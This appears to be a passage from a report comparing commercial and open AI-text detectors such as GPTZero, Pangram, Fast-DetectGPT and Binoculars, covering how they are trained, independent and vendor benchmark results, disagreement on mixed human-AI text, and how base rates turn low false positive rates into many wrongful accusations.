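GPTZero is now a classifier trained on labelled examples. Adam and colleagues list about 28 million documents in its training database, more than half of them news. The company generates machine text with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and adds paraphrased text so that the detector learns to recognise it. The classifier labels each document human, AI or mixed, and gives each sentence a probability of being AI-generated. Training minimises a weighted sum of document-level and sentence-level errors.

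Its main competitor, Pangram, also uses a trained classifier. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes both products as trained on human texts and AI-generated "mirrors" of them. Pangram divides a long document into segments, gives each a probability and combines the results, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

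An open language model can still be part of such a detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tests an open version of Pangram based on Llama-3.2-3B. But training has turned the model into a classifier, so the detector's output no longer depends on the probability the model assigns to each token. This makes the method more like the RoBERTa and Longformer classifiers than like Binoculars. Anyone can run a public surrogate, including someone trying to avoid detection.

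### Commercial detectors compared with open surrogates

Saha and colleagues ran the most useful independent comparison. They collected 3,499 peer reviews written before 2018 and had several language models write new reviews of the same papers or polish the human ones. For three surrogate methods (log-likelihood, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars), they set the threshold so that the detector flagged no human reviews in a separate calibration set. Fast-DetectGPT was the best of the three.

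| Detector | Fully AI-generated reviews caught | Human reviews flagged | Human reviews polished by AI, flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.3% | 0% | 3.1% |
| GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 70% | 0.2% | 4.6% |

Pangram was clearly better than Fast-DetectGPT, catching far more machine text without flagging any human reviews. The comparison with GPTZero is less exact, because Fast-DetectGPT would also catch more at a false positive rate of 1%. Pangram and GPTZero may both have been trained on the public dataset that the human reviews come from, so Saha and colleagues think the commercial results may be optimistic.

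They also tested a partial remedy for the missing prompt. Someone who asks a chatbot for a review usually gives it the paper, so they had the surrogates score each review with the paper as context. This raised recall but also the false positive rate. Human reviewers repeat a paper's terms and claims too, so the added context makes their reviews more predictable.

GPTZero's own tests show a much wider gap. Adam and colleagues used text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. They fixed the false positive rate at 1% for the surrogate methods and used the commercial detectors' own thresholds. Recall was:

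| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 33.0% | 41.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 22.4% | 96.0% | 97.4% |
| Scientific abstracts | 4.4% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 99.2% |
| Paper reviews | 2.7% | 1.8% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Product reviews | 0.1% | 1.2% | 88.8% | 98.3% |

Both commercial products' reported accuracies imply false positive rates of at most about 0.4%, so they did not gain their lead by flagging more human texts. But a vendor chose the data and ran the tests, and it used Binoculars with a Llama 2 pair instead of the usual Falcon pair. Fast-DetectGPT caught 2.7% of AI-written paper reviews in the vendor's test and 70% in the independent test, where its false positive rate was lower. Newer source models, different surrogates or different prompts could explain the gap, so neither figure reliably predicts how many it would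 catch in another set of reviews.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Binoculars, with Falcon as the surrogate, caught 72.7% of the fully AI-generated text from RAID, about the same as the open Pangram model's 72.0%. On text written by a person together with a language model, Binoculars caught 34% and the Pangram model caught 94%. Binoculars also missed more than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI-generated, while the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than a quarter AI-generated.

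Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared commercial detectors at fixed limits on the false positive rate. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching text by four chatbots. They did not test a surrogate method, and their open baseline was OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 text. The table gives the share of machine text missed, from the easiest chatbot to the hardest:

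| Detector | False positives limited to 0.5% | Limited to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.71%, or about 14 passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. If those passages had the highest possible score, GPTZero could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing, which would explain the 100% figure. The result shows that users could not make GPTZero stricter, although it worked well at its usual setting.

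*Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human and all 200 AI-generated texts. With only 200 human texts, however, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

The best human readers can compete with these products. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had five people who often write with language models judge 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article and beat most of the detectors in the study. GPTZero objects that the paper did not state which version of its detector was tested, and argues that comparisons mean little without the version because the product changes often.

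### Deployed detectors disagree about mixed text

Low error rates on purely human or purely machine text do not show how accurate a detector is on text that mixes the two. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports a test of GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. GPTZero's label differed from Pangram's for 10 of the articles labelled human and 108 of those labelled AI, even though the researchers counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so the test cannot show which detector was right.

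The treatment of the "mixed" label also changes the false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Each had a very low false positive rate when only the "AI" label counted as a detection. For GPTZero, also counting "mixed" and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate by an order of magnitude.

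Saha and colleagues found that both products labelled about 3% of AI-polished human reviews as "AI" rather than "mixed". Such errors matter when rules allow AI polishing but not AI writing. Pangram had announced that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were AI-generated, and Saha and colleagues warn that this figure probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

A rule based on how much of a document is flagged can be more cautious than a single verdict. The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track applied such a rule to Pangram's results and rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%. Errors in different parts of a paper may not be independent, because one author's style runs through the whole paper. If they were independent, a polished paper would hardly ever have half of its text flagged.

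### How many flagged essays are human

The share of flagged essays that people actually wrote depends on how common chatbot essays are. With π for the share of essays by chatbots, f for the false positive rate and r for recall:

share of flagged essays that are human = (1 − π)·f / [(1 − π)·f + π·r]

Suppose that a university checks 10,000 essays, 10% of them by chatbots, with a detector that has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 700 of the 1,000 chatbot essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. Of the 790 flagged essays, 90 are human, or 11%. If only 1% of the essays came from chatbots, it would flag 70 chatbot essays and 99 human ones, and most of the accusations would be false. Other false positive rates give these shares, with recall held at 70%:

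| False positive rate | Human share of flagged essays, 10% by chatbots | Human share, 1% by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 11% | 59% |
| 5% | 39% | 88% |
| 61% | 89% | 99% |

The last row uses the average rate for TOEFL essays in the 2023 test. Even a low false positive rate leads to many wrongful accusations when a detector checks many texts. Saha and colleagues calculate that if reviewers had written all of the roughly 75,000 reviews for NeurIPS 2025 themselves, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations. A rate of 3% would mean 2,250.

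A low overall false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for a minority of students. If a detector wrongly flags 0.2% of essays by 95% of the students and 16% of essays by the other 5%, its overall false positive rate is about 1%. A university that checked only the overall rate would miss that the 5% were receiving about four-fifths of the false accusations.
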